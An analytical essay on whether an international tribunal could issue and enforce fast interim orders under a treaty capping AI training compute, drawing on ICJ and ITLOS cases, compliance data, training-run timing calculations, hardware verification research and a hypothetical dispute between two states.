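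The arbitration continued without Russia. In November 2014 the arbitrators confirmed the narrow reading of Russia's statement. In August 2015 they held that Russia had broken UNCLOS by boarding and seizing the ship without Dutch consent, and again by failing to carry out the ITLOS order promptly. In July 2017 they awarded the Netherlands about 5.4 million euros plus interest. Russia did not accept the awards, but in May 2019 the two governments announced a settlement under which Russia paid 2.7 million euros.

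The Netherlands got its people back within about five weeks of the order, its ship within nine months and half the money it was owed within six years. Those delays were tolerable in a dispute about a protest, but an AI training run ordered to stop "immediately" would probably have finished before the ship was returned.

### China and the South China Sea

The Philippines began an Annex VII arbitration against China in January 2013, and China sent the papers back. China would not appoint an arbitrator, so the president of ITLOS chose four of the five, including the one China was entitled to appoint. These appointments let the case go ahead, but Chinese officials have cited them ever since to argue that the panel was biased.

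In December 2014 China published a position paper, arguing mainly that the dispute was really about sovereignty over islands, which UNCLOS does not govern, and that China's declaration under Article 298 excluded any dispute involving sea boundaries. The arbitrators treated the paper as a preliminary objection and held a separate hearing on it. In October 2015 they accepted jurisdiction over seven of the 15 Philippine claims and postponed most of the rest to the merits stage.

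The tribunal ruled largely in favour of the Philippines on 12 July 2016. It found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources inside the "nine-dash line", which covers most of the South China Sea, and held that China had unlawfully interfered with Philippine fishing and oil exploration. China's foreign ministry declared the award null and void the same day.

The Philippines never asked for interim measures. While the case was pending, China built about 13 square kilometres of new land on seven reefs and added runways and harbours. The arbitrators held that China had aggravated the dispute and destroyed evidence of what the reefs had been like before, but by then the islands were finished. China might well have ignored an interim order too, but the Philippines lost the chance to have judges call the work unlawful while other governments could still have tried to stop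 it.

China did later act as if part of the award applied. The arbitrators had held that Filipino fishermen had a traditional right to fish at Scarborough Shoal, and in October 2016 China let them return to the waters around it. Officials credited better relations with the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, and did not mention the award. China allowed the access only while it suited its interests, and its coast guard later drove boats away again. In September 2025 the government announced a nature reserve at the shoal.

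### How often states obey

States have a fairly good record of complying with final judgments, despite the three famous refusals. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2026) reviews the main studies. In 2004, Constanze Schulte found only four cases in which a state had openly defied an ICJ judgment. That same year, Colter Paulson counted full compliance with 80 percent of decisions up to 1987 and 60 percent of those from 1987 to 2004. In 2014, Joan Donoghue, then a judge at the Court, put the overall figure at perhaps three-quarters and warned that it depends on how one classifies the cases.

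States comply with interim orders much less often. Schulte called the record "far from satisfactory", and Matei Alexianu's 2023 study found a compliance rate of around 50 percent, which had fallen in recent years. According to Beamguard, that figure covers only orders made since the *LaGrand* judgment of 2001, so the states involved knew the orders were binding. The Court also makes interim orders much more often now, with eight in the year to July 2024 compared with ten in its first fifty years.

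States obey procedural orders far more often than orders about conduct. Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026) puts compliance at 100 percent for procedural orders, such as an order to send the Court a report, and 50 percent for orders about conduct. But the Court tends not to order a report when it is unlikely to get one. Gapsa (2022) notes that the Court asked Myanmar for regular reports in 2020 but did not ask Russia for any in 2022, perhaps because it expected Russia to disobey.

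Governments are also more likely to obey if the order concerns one person or one ship. In December 2012 ITLOS ordered Ghana to release the *ARA Libertad*, an Argentine navy ship that a Ghanaian court had detained for a creditor of Argentina, and the ship sailed four days later. In 2017 the ICJ ordered Pakistan to delay executing Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian it had convicted of spying, and Pakistan has not executed him. Governments at war are far less likely to obey. According to Garay and colleagues, the respondents largely ignored the orders in the genocide cases against Myanmar, Russia and Israel. In February 2023 the ICJ ordered Azerbaijan to ensure free movement along the road to Nagorno-Karabakh, where a blockade had cut off 120,000 ethnic Armenians. *Provisional Measures at the ICJ in the Cases of Armenia and Azerbaijan* (Baghdassarian 2023) reported 43 days later that nothing had changed.

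This difference may explain much of the decline. Beamguard attributes 15 of 26 recent measures to the Security Council's paralysis or lack of interest, so the Court now gets disputes that the Council would once have been expected to handle. Suppose states obey 70 percent of orders in ordinary disputes and 10 percent of orders about wars. If the share of orders that concern wars rises from a fifth to half, the overall rate falls from 58 percent to 40 percent, even though no government has become less obedient.

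For an AI treaty, the type of order therefore matters more than the average compliance rate. A government might well obey an order to keep its logs or file a report. It would probably treat an order to halt its most advanced training run more like an order to stop a military operation, particularly if it believed a rival was continuing.

### Did the order make the difference?

Even these rates are weak evidence of what the orders achieved, because a state can do what an order requires for other reasons, as Russia may have done in the *Arctic Sunrise* case. The amnesty that freed the activists marked the twentieth anniversary of Russia's constitution and also covered thousands of other people. Russia was about to host the Winter Olympics in Sochi, and several governments had been pressing it to let their citizens go. Burke had suggested in November that Russia could release the ship through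 its own courts, which would satisfy the order in practice while letting Russia maintain that ITLOS had no jurisdiction. A government that takes this route will deny that the order influenced it, whether or not it did.

Russia did something similar after ITLOS ordered it in May 2019 to release the Ukrainian naval vessels and their crews. It freed the men in September, in a prisoner exchange, and returned the ships in November. Researchers could count this as compliance, because Russia did everything the order required, or as a breach, because it took almost six months. *State Compliance with Provisional Measures Orders of the ICJ* (Vosloo, 2024) provides a dataset on compliance with ICJ orders from 1947 to 2023, which lets other researchers check such choices.

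Compliance is also harder to count when an order is vague or the state that brought the case does not report a breach. In December 2023 the ICJ told Venezuela not to change the situation in the Essequibo region, which Guyana governs and Venezuela claims. Two days later Venezuela held a referendum on making the region a Venezuelan state. Magliveras (2025) notes that Guyana never complained to the Court about the vote and concludes that the judges will not take up an apparent breach on their own initiative. In May 2025 the Court ordered Venezuela not to hold elections in the territory. The Venezuelan government rejected the order and held an election for a governor of the region that month, but voters cast their ballots on the Venezuelan side of the border.

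An order can matter even if the state does not obey it. *Why the ICJ's Provisional Measures Matter Even if Israel Doesn't Immediately Comply* (Alexianu 2024) argues that an order shows both sides how strong the case looks and gives critics abroad an authoritative text to cite. Alexianu notes that Israel declassified documents meant to show that its leaders had tried to protect civilians a few days before the January 2024 order in South Africa's genocide case against Israel. He also expected the order to help campaigners in the Netherlands who were suing to stop exports of fighter aircraft parts to Israel. A Dutch appeal court ordered a halt that February, but because of the risk of war crimes rather than the genocide claim. The Dutch Supreme Court later returned the decision to the government.

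Alexianu is right that looking only at immediate compliance misses these effects. But most take months or years, so they may still help people in a long war, though they would come too late to stop a training run.

### Reports that the public can read

Courts have tried to make disobedience more visible. ITLOS requires both parties to report their steps to comply with each interim order. The ICJ was slower to monitor compliance. From 1978, Article 78 of its Rules of Court allowed it to ask the parties for information about an order, and since 2020 a committee of three judges has monitored how states carry out orders. But the Court kept the states' reports confidential. According to Völkerrechtsblog, it had published such reports only once, in the Icelandic fishing cases of the 1970s.

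On 17 December 2025 the Court amended Article 78, with effect from 2 February 2026. The first paragraph now expressly allows the Court to request a report by a fixed date. The main change is in the second paragraph, which requires the Court to publish the report or parts of it as soon as possible after hearing the parties' views. The Court can decide otherwise only if a party objects, and it may publish despite an objection. On 12 January 2026, before the amendment took effect, the Court released all twelve of Myanmar's reports on the Rohingya, almost 1,600 pages, with The Gambia's comments. Neither government objected, so nobody yet knows how the judges would treat a state that insisted on secrecy.

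*The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026) gives arguments for and against making public states' reports on their compliance with provisional measures. A government that has to report publicly may comply more fully, and investigators and other courts can use its reports. But it may also refuse to report if the subject is sensitive, or write the report as propaganda. The amended rule gives the other side no express right to publish a reply.

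The rule would be very hard to uphold in an AI dispute. A report on a halted training run might reveal where a country keeps its chips and how it trains its models, and a defence ministry would rather break the reporting duty than publish that. The useful part of the report is whether the run has stopped. Inspectors could confirm this to the tribunal, which could publish their answer and keep the technical details confidential.

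### Who can enforce an order

Breaking a binding interim order is unlawful in itself, so a state that does so must stop and make reparation for the harm. The arbitrators in the *Arctic Sunrise* case applied this rule against Russia, but the ICJ has been more lenient. In 2015 it found that Nicaragua had broken an order by digging two channels and stationing troops in territory that Costa Rica claimed. It treated that finding as sufficient redress for the breach and refused to make Nicaragua pay Costa Rica's legal costs. A penalty like that would not deter a government deciding whether to finish a valuable model.

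Under Article 94(2) of the UN Charter, the winner of an ICJ case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, and the Council may recommend or decide on measures. Garay and colleagues report that the Council has never used this power. The article refers only to judgments, so lawyers dispute whether it covers interim orders. In 1951, Britain asked the Council to enforce the interim order about the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which Iran had ignored. The Council postponed the debate until the Court had ruled on its own jurisdiction, and Britain's attempt failed along with the case.

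The veto is a bigger obstacle to enforcement than the wording of the UN Charter. In October 1986 Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance with the International Court of Justice's judgment against the United States. Eleven members voted in favour and three abstained, but the United States vetoed the resolution. The United States and China, the states with the most advanced AI, could each veto a similar resolution against themselves or a friendly state. An AI tribunal outside the UN would have no such enforcement route unless its treaty created one, though the parties to UNCLOS have managed without one.

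Garay and colleagues want other states to take over enforcement. They argue that every state has an interest in a court that can settle disputes peacefully, because the UN Charter bans the use of force, and that each state therefore owes all the others a duty to obey the court's decisions. Any state could then respond to disobedience with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a trade agreement. States could also act together through the UN General Assembly, or refuse to elect the disobedient state's candidates as judges.

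One objection to the proposal is that the ICJ's Statute makes a decision binding only between the parties to the case. Garay and colleagues answer that other states can still have an interest in whether the decision is obeyed, even though they are not bound by it. They also consider the worry that powerful states would use countermeasures far more effectively than weak ones. This worry is serious for AI because the United States could cut off almost any country's supply of advanced chips, and few countries could do much in return.

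An AI treaty could avoid the legal argument by stating what happens when a state disobeys, as World Trade Organization rules do. If a WTO member loses a case and does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, and only a consensus of members can block the request. The winner may withdraw only trade benefits worth roughly as much as those it lost, and arbitrators can check the amount. An AI treaty could require all members to stop supplying a state with advanced chips and chip-making machinery once the tribunal certifies that the state has missed the deadline in an order, and until it complies. No council would have to vote, so neither leading state could veto the sanction. The United States could still refuse to sanction a friendly state, but it would be openly breaking the treaty.

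### Leaving the treaty during a case

A state that does not want to obey or face sanctions may withdraw from the treaty. This does not normally end a case that has already begun, because a tribunal's jurisdiction depends on whether both states had consented on the day the claimant filed. Liechtenstein sued Guatemala at the ICJ in December 1951, about six weeks before Guatemala's optional clause declaration expired. The Court held in 1953 that the expiry could not take away jurisdiction it already had. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, leaving a treaty frees a state from future duties but does not cancel obligations that arose while it was a party.

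A notice period gives other states time to file a case before a withdrawal takes effect. In November 2012 Colombia lost a large area of sea to Nicaragua at the ICJ, and eight days later it gave notice that it was leaving the Pact of Bogotá, the regional treaty that had given the Court jurisdiction. The withdrawal took effect a year later. Nicaragua filed a new case the day before, accusing Colombia of ignoring the judgment. The Court accepted the case, and in 2022 it also ruled on similar incidents that took place after Colombia had left. That precedent would help a state complaining about a training programme that continued past the withdrawal date.

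An interim order may lapse when a state withdraws from the treaty, even if the case continues. The order protects rights under the treaty until judgment, and once a state has left, the treaty's cap no longer limits what it may train. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End* makes a comparable argument about the 2022 order for Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine. After the Court decided that the Genocide Convention did not cover the invasion, the right that the order protected no longer had a basis in that treaty, so the order had arguably lapsed. Unless an AI treaty expressly keeps interim orders in force after withdrawal, a government could wait out the notice period and lawfully restart its training run while the case about its earlier conduct continued.

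Proposals for AI agreements differ on how much notice a state should give before withdrawing. Finke (2026) recommends four months in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He imagines a treaty that includes China and the NATO countries, and a state outside it that has just acquired enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit. The members would want to be free of the treaty in time to stay ahead of that state, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. That notice period would be at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements Finke uses for comparison, so most of them require more notice.

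Withdrawal takes twelve months under the book version of the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. During that time, the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under international supervision. The draft's provisions on the use of force would still apply to the state after it left.

Four months' notice would allow enough time for an urgent order, since ITLOS issued its order in the *Arctic Sunrise* case within 49 days of the start of the arbitration. But an arbitral tribunal may need about 104 days to form if the respondent refuses to help, which would leave it barely two weeks to act before the state left the treaty. Twelve months would give the judges much more time. It would also make leaving nearly pointless for a state that obeyed the disarmament rules, and Finke warns that governments are more likely to violate a treaty if they have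 no acceptable way to leave it. A compromise would require twelve months' notice in general and four if inspectors confirmed that a state outside the treaty was preparing to exceed the cap.

Even if an agreement had no exit clause, the Vienna Convention would sometimes allow a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks this might apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. The argument would be weak if the negotiators had discussed that danger, and the ICJ has been strict about such claims, rejecting Iceland's in 1973.

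Another gap is that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal but doesn't say what happens if a state suspends its notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, with one day left. In January 2003 it announced that it was ending the suspension and would be out the next day. Governments still disagree about whether it ever left lawfully. An AI treaty should require a state that suspends its notice to start the whole period again if it later decides to leave.

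## Could a tribunal be fast enough and understand the evidence?

A tribunal could fail even if a government accepted it and intended to obey it. The tribunal's order might arrive after the training run had finished, or the judges might be unable to tell what the computers had been doing. Supporters of a technical council make both objections. Past cases give a good idea of how serious the problem of delay is.

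### How long the judges take

| Case | Request | Hearing | Order | Time from request to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaGrand (Germany v. United States) | 2 March 1999 | None | 3 March 1999 | About a day |
| Jadhav (India v. Pakistan) | 8 May 2017 | 15 May | 18 May 2017 | 10 days |
| Ukraine v. Russia | 26 February 2022 | 7 March | 16 March 2022 | 18 days |
| Arctic Sunrise (Netherlands v. Russia) | 21 October 2013 | 6 November | 22 November 2013 | 32 days |
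| Sudan v. United Arab Emirates | 5 March 2025 | 10 April | 5 May 2025 (refused) | 61 days |

According to the ICJ's order in *LaGrand Case (Germany v. United States of America)* (1999), Germany filed its request at 7.30 p.m. in The Hague. Arizona planned to execute LaGrand at 3 p.m. the next day, which was 11 p.m. in The Hague. The Court's vice-president met both governments at 9 a.m., and Germany asked for an order without a hearing. The American representative objected that Germany had filed very late and that the judges should hear both sides first. The judges went ahead without a hearing, and the ICJ scheduled its decision for 7 p.m., 23 and a half hours after the request. The UN (1999) noted that the Court had never before ordered measures on its own initiative without any other proceedings.

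The judges could move that fast because they needed few facts, mainly the date of the execution and proof that both states had joined the treaty. Even so, the Court's American president, Stephen Schwebel, wrote that he had "profound reservations" about the procedure, though he did not oppose the order.

A tribunal under the law of the sea could not have skipped the hearing, because UNCLOS guarantees both sides a chance to be heard. But hearings account for only part of the delay. In the *Arctic Sunrise* case, ITLOS began deliberating two days before the hearing, which lasted one day and which Russia did not attend. It still took 16 days after the hearing to deliver its order.

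### How long a training run takes

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022. Each can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training. (Colfax, a hardware reseller, lists twice that, but only for calculations that skip some of the zeros.) Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that the developer gets 40 percent of the top speed:

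10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second.

At that rate, the data centre reaches 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in about 2.9 days. A run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the size of DeepSeek-V3, takes 8.7 days.

Those chips are already old. Nvidia's Rubin chip, now in full production, performs 4 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision and 17.5 × 10^15 at 8-bit precision. Some developers do part of their training at 8-bit precision.

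| 10,000 chips at 40 percent of top speed | 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 2.9 days | 8.7 days | 29 days |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 17 hours | 2.2 days | 7.2 days |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 4 hours | 12 hours | 1.7 days |

The calculation assumes that nothing breaks and that the training data is ready. The 40 percent figure is probably optimistic for 8-bit training. But even if the Rubin times doubled, a run at the cap would still finish long before most of the orders in the first table. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI, found that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In June 2025, the largest had the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^24 operations in a little over two hours.

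A tribunal would have more time to stop the largest training runs. Developers have used extra chips to train bigger models rather than to finish sooner, and Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, towards an economic limit of around nine months. The largest run in Epoch AI's published figures, Grok 4, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If a state attempted a run of that size over 90 days, it would pass the 10^24 cap within five hours, but it would have done only a fifth of the work after 18 days, the time the order took in *Ukraine v. Russia*. An order at that speed would come too late to prevent the breach but early enough to stop the state from finishing the model.

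The objection that a tribunal would be too slow is therefore serious if the cap is low, but fairly weak if the danger comes from the very largest runs. Drafters still cannot ignore the short runs, because Scher and colleagues expect models trained with 10^24 FLOP to become more capable as training methods improve.

### Ways to act sooner

A treaty could create a standing emergency chamber. ITLOS has a five-judge chamber that can order interim measures, subject to the full tribunal's review, when the full tribunal is not in session or too few of its members are available. The chamber has never used this power. Commercial arbitration has moved faster. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce aims to appoint an emergency arbitrator within 24 hours of a request, and the arbitrator normally has five days to decide. Investors have used this procedure against governments.

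An AI chamber could have judges and engineers on call and a 48-hour deadline. But if the duty list were public, a government could wait to file until judges it liked were on duty. The tribunal could prevent this by drawing the judges by lot after each request arrives.

The tribunal's president could act even sooner, pending a hearing. An ICJ president can only call on the parties to act in a way that would let a later order be effective. The vice-president did this by letter to the United States on the day Germany filed, to no effect. The ICJ's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, originally let its president order interim measures alone. Max Huber did so in January 1927, while the judges were not sitting, in Belgium's case against China over the ending of a treaty. In the 1930s the judges reserved that power for the full court.

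An AI treaty could revive the president's power for a freeze of, say, 72 hours. American federal judges can similarly issue a temporary restraining order, normally for at most 14 days, before hearing the other side. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, freezing 10,000 H100s for 72 hours would cost about $1.4 million, which is small compared with the possible harm. But the president might see only the accuser's evidence. The treaty could require the accuser to disclose facts that help the accused government, and could give that government a few hours to reply by video.

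Under an automatic standstill, the complaint itself would stop the run. American procurement law works this way. If a losing bidder protests in time to the Government Accountability Office, the agency must normally suspend the contract until the office decides, which can take 100 days. In April 2021 Blue Origin and Dynetics protested against NASA's choice of SpaceX to build a moon lander. NASA suspended the work for three months, until the office rejected both protests.

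Governments would have even more reason than companies to use such a rule against their rivals. If 20 members could each trigger one five-day standstill a year, they could close a competitor's data centre for 100 days a year without winning a case. American agencies can override a suspension for urgent reasons, but an accused government with the same right would probably always use it. A better safeguard would be to allow a standstill only if inspectors certify that monitoring equipment has raised an alarm or that the site's operator has refused them entry.

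The tribunal would also need the power to dismiss abusive complaints quickly. Article 294 of UNCLOS lets a tribunal dismiss a claim that is an abuse of legal process, but only in certain disputes about a coastal state's rights. An AI treaty should extend this rule to every urgent request.

Of these remedies, the president's short freeze followed by a hearing before the emergency chamber seems the most useful, because it is quick and a mistaken freeze does little harm. But a complaint can't stop a four-hour run in time. For runs that short, the treaty has to require advance approval, as Scher and colleagues do for declared runs above 10^22 FLOP, so that disputes arise before training starts.

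### Experts who advise the judges

Judges with no technical training already decide disputes about fish stocks and river pollution. Under Article 289 of UNCLOS, a tribunal can choose at least two scientific or technical experts, in consultation with the parties, to sit with the judges without voting. It can do this at either party's request or on its own initiative.

Experts who sit with the judges can correct a misunderstanding before it reaches the judgment. But the parties may never hear the experts' advice, in which case they cannot challenge it. In 2010 the ICJ decided a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill without appointing experts. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma dissented, and also criticised the Court's practice of consulting experts privately in other cases. An AI tribunal should give its experts' advice to both sides in writing. It may struggle to find neutral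 experts, since most people who have managed a very large training run work for a few American and Chinese companies.

In the *Land Reclamation* case, ITLOS used experts differently. Singapore was extending its coast into the Straits of Johor, and Malaysia feared damage to its own waters. Malaysia began an arbitration in July 2003 and in September asked ITLOS to order a temporary halt to the work. On 8 October, 33 days after the request, the judges unanimously told the two governments to set up a joint group of independent experts to report on the effects within a year. They let the project continue but ordered Singapore not to carry it out in ways that might cause irreparable harm to Malaysia's rights or serious harm to the marine environment.

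Each government chose half of the experts, who delivered a joint report in November 2004. Once the two governments had a set of facts that both trusted, they did not need the arbitrators to decide who was right, and they settled in April 2005. Singapore agreed to change the shape of part of the new shoreline and to compensate Malaysian fishermen, and the arbitrators turned the settlement into an award that September.

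A year-long study would be too slow for a training run, but an AI treaty could speed up the same method. Members could agree on a list of engineers in advance, and the tribunal could send a joint team from that list to the data centre within days. The team would also have a narrower task than the experts in the straits, who had to predict currents and erosion, because it would mostly have to establish what had already happened.

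### Evidence that a government keeps secret

The joint team would soon ask for something the accused government did not want to show. The ICJ faced this problem in its first case. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who laid the mines. The Court held in 1949 that because Albania alone controlled those waters, Britain could rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. Naval experts the Court appointed visited the coast and concluded that Albanian lookouts must have noticed anyone laying mines there. The judges found that Albania knew about the mines and was responsible for failing to warn the ships.

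This part of the judgment would help a state that complains about a data centre it cannot enter. Another part would help the accused state, because the judges drew no conclusion when Britain refused the Court's request for the navy's orders to the ships on the grounds that they were secret.

The Court was similarly cautious in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Serbia supplied minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out, and Bosnia asked the judges to demand the full text. They refused, and in 2007 the majority defended that decision, partly because Bosnia had plenty of other documents. The Court's vice-president, Al-Khasawneh, thought the missing passages might have answered the central questions in the case.

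Other tribunals have been stricter. In 1997 the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that Croatia could not withhold documents just by invoking national security, but allowed a single judge to examine sensitive ones in private. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body held that a panel could draw adverse conclusions from Canada's refusal to hand over information about aircraft financing. In the later disputes over Airbus and Boeing, WTO panels let approved people read the most sensitive company data on isolated computers at secure sites.

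The aircraft procedure is probably the best model for AI, because it protected commercial secrets while letting both sides argue about them. Military secrets would need more protection. The tribunal's engineers could examine the logs inside the data centre and take away only their answers to agreed questions, such as how many operations a run had used.

Drafters who copied UNCLOS would also have to leave out Article 302, which lets a state withhold information if disclosing it would harm its essential security interests. In an AI treaty, a state could use that article to refuse almost any request for logs.

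### What instruments can show

Even a government that wanted to prove its innocence would need a reliable way to do so. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think a state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers improve them substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation than the technical methods.

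Researchers made some of that progress in 2026, most clearly in identifying what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces of a chip's electrical activity for *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). Their software distinguished training from running finished models, and from work unrelated to AI, with 97 percent accuracy.

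*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method closer to what a treaty would need. A monitor recorded a chip's current during permitted work, then looked for current that differed from that record. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The experiment used one chip and a very small model, but a treaty would have to cover thousands of chips doing many kinds of work. The alarm shows only that the chip did something its operator had not declared, so an undeclared scientific simulation would set it off as easily as forbidden training. If the original recordings are incomplete or corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with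 known examples of training.

A power meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham, describes a method for detecting training runs from the regular rise and fall in electricity use as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs that nobody had tried to hide. Against the best disguise the three researchers found, it detected 87 percent of runs over a day of observation, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. They have not tested it on a real data centre.

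Judges would need to treat even such a low error rate carefully. Suppose a site secretly trains a model on one day in every 1,000. Over a million days of monitoring at many such sites, the meter would raise 870 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 47 percent of alarms would be right. An alarm would justify sending inspectors at once, but it would be weak grounds for finding a state in breach.

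It is harder still to measure *how much* computing took place, which is what a training cap limits. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared work could be hidden behind an electricity reading that looks normal. In the worst case, for an older Nvidia chip, the hidden work could equal 116 percent of the machine's capacity at its declared settings. The figure can exceed 100 percent because chips work faster in simpler number formats. It fell to about 6 percent when the verifier could rerun the declared work under known conditions and the operator faced other restrictions. A tribunal that must decide whether a run exceeded the cap should therefore order a rerun rather than rely on the electricity records.

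Kimpson and colleagues also distinguish the operations a chip performs from those the training method requires. The two totals can differ because developers sometimes repeat calculations to save memory. The treaty has to specify which total the cap limits. Otherwise, engineers could agree on every measurement without settling the legal question of whether there was a breach.

Records of a site's communications could help identify what ran there. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that records the traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, for later checking by methods both sides trust. The design does not cover undeclared computers.

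Inspectors can already do some of this work in person. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use now, although it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, which would combine short-notice inspections with destructive tests of sample chips and constant checks for deception, is not yet feasible.

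These instruments can be installed only at known sites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellites and other methods can mostly find data centres with at least the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, if nobody is hiding them. Below that size, the cooling equipment starts to look like that of a hospital or hotel. They cannot rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. On the assumptions above, a site of that size could reach 10^24 FLOP in seven hours to three days. Their detection estimate relies on public research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

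A government that relied on secret intelligence to find such a site would face the same problem as Britain with its naval orders, because it might have to reveal its sources to persuade the judges. A whistleblower's testimony could be easier to use in court. For a hidden data centre, testimony from an engineer who worked there may be the best evidence the tribunal receives. But Baker and colleagues caution that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. The treaty could encourage witnesses to come forward by offering them asylum and letting judges hear them in private.

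## What an interim order about a state's AI system could require

In this hypothetical case, states A and B have ratified an AI agreement that caps the training of any one model at 10^25 FLOP. The cap covers every operation that changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so refining a finished model counts toward the same cap. A company in B has a data centre with chips equivalent to 40,000 Nvidia H100s. It declared a training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and reported six days later that the run had finished, but the site's electricity use did not fall. Two weeks later, an engineer at the site told A's embassy that training had continued under another project name and that the company was aiming for 10^26 FLOP.

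At 40 percent of top speed, these chips perform about 1.4 × 10^24 operations a day. If the engineer is right, the model has already had nearly three times the permitted training, and the run will finish in 52 days. B denies this and says the chips are now serving customers. It argues that because the defence ministry is one of those customers, the matter concerns national security and lies outside the tribunal's jurisdiction.

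Suppose the agreement contains these clauses:

1. By ratifying, each Party accepts the Tribunal's jurisdiction over disputes about this Agreement, the technical committee's decisions and the Tribunal's own orders. The Tribunal decides whether it has jurisdiction. Parties may not make reservations.
2. Clause 1 does not cover the use of AI by armed forces in operations, or training at a military site that a Party registered when it joined. The Tribunal decides whether a site is on the register and within the register's limits on computing power.
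3. On an urgent request, the President may freeze an activity for up to 72 hours. Within that time an emergency chamber of three judges, drawn by lot and advised by two engineers, hears both Parties and decides.
4. The chamber may order any interim measure needed to protect a Party's rights or prevent serious harm, and must choose the least burdensome one that would work. It may halt training only if the claimant has the better argument on jurisdiction. Its orders are binding.
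5. A halt ends after 30 days unless the chamber renews it. The full Tribunal rules on jurisdiction within 60 days of the first order, not counting any delay the respondent causes. Either Party may ask for a review if the facts change. Withdrawal from the Agreement does not end an order.
6. A claimant pays the direct cost of a halt that proves unjustified, up to a limit that the chamber sets.

A files its request on day 0, with the electricity records and the engineer's statement. The president freezes all training at the site and any copying of the model, but lets the company continue serving customers. On day 1 B raises its objection, and the chamber checks the register and finds that the data centre is not on it. B also argues that the army uses the company's models, but A's complaint is about training, not about how soldiers use a finished model. A therefore has the better argument on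 jurisdiction.

At the hearing on day 2, B promises that no training will take place but refuses to let anyone check. That refusal, together with the electricity records, makes A's complaint plausible. On day 3 the chamber orders B to keep the run paused, preserve the weights and logs, admit inspectors within 24 hours, prevent any transfer or release of the model, and report every week. By day 12 the inspectors have established from the logs that the company had used 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, just over a quarter of the planned training, when the president stopped the run. The chamber renews the halt before it expires. The full tribunal confirms its jurisdiction on day 55, and some months later it finds B in breach and orders B to have the model deleted under supervision.

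If B had to accept the tribunal's jurisdiction separately and had not done so, the case would stop on day 0. The registrar could only forward the application and ask whether B consented. A would have to rely on the agreement's ordinary inspections, which B would need to delay for only 52 days. If B had accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction but kept a security exclusion and the right to decide when it applied, A's urgent request might even end its whole case, as Sudan's did.

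Under the council that Scher and colleagues propose, A might wait indefinitely for an inspection, and B could veto it if B were the United States or China. But their draft contains a stronger power than any in the six clauses. If the technical body decides it cannot verify what a site's chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors or instruments must continuously confirm that they stay off. The technical body could make that decision without a hearing or a finding of breach. The shutdown would also cut off the company's customers, and B would receive nothing under the draft if the suspicion turned out to be wrong.

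### Five possible orders

The chamber's five orders differ greatly in what they cost B and in whether anyone could undo them. The table's figures are based on an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Order to B | What it protects | Can the tribunal undo it? | Cost to B | How to check obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | A's right to have B stay under the cap | Mostly, though the company cannot recover the time | About $1.9 million a day in idle chips | Seals, cameras, current sensors |
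| Preserve weights and logs | The evidence, and the tribunal's power to decide what happens to the model | Yes | Storage | Digital fingerprints of the files, taken on the first day and compared later |
| Admit inspectors | A's right to verification | No, because inspectors cannot forget what they saw | Possible loss of secrets | The inspectors report any refusal |
| Bar transfer or release | Everyone outside the data centre | Yes | Delayed sales | Records of network traffic, searches, whistleblowers |
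| Report regularly | The tribunal's ability to adjust its orders | Not once a report is public | Staff time, some secrets | Comparison with the inspectors' findings |

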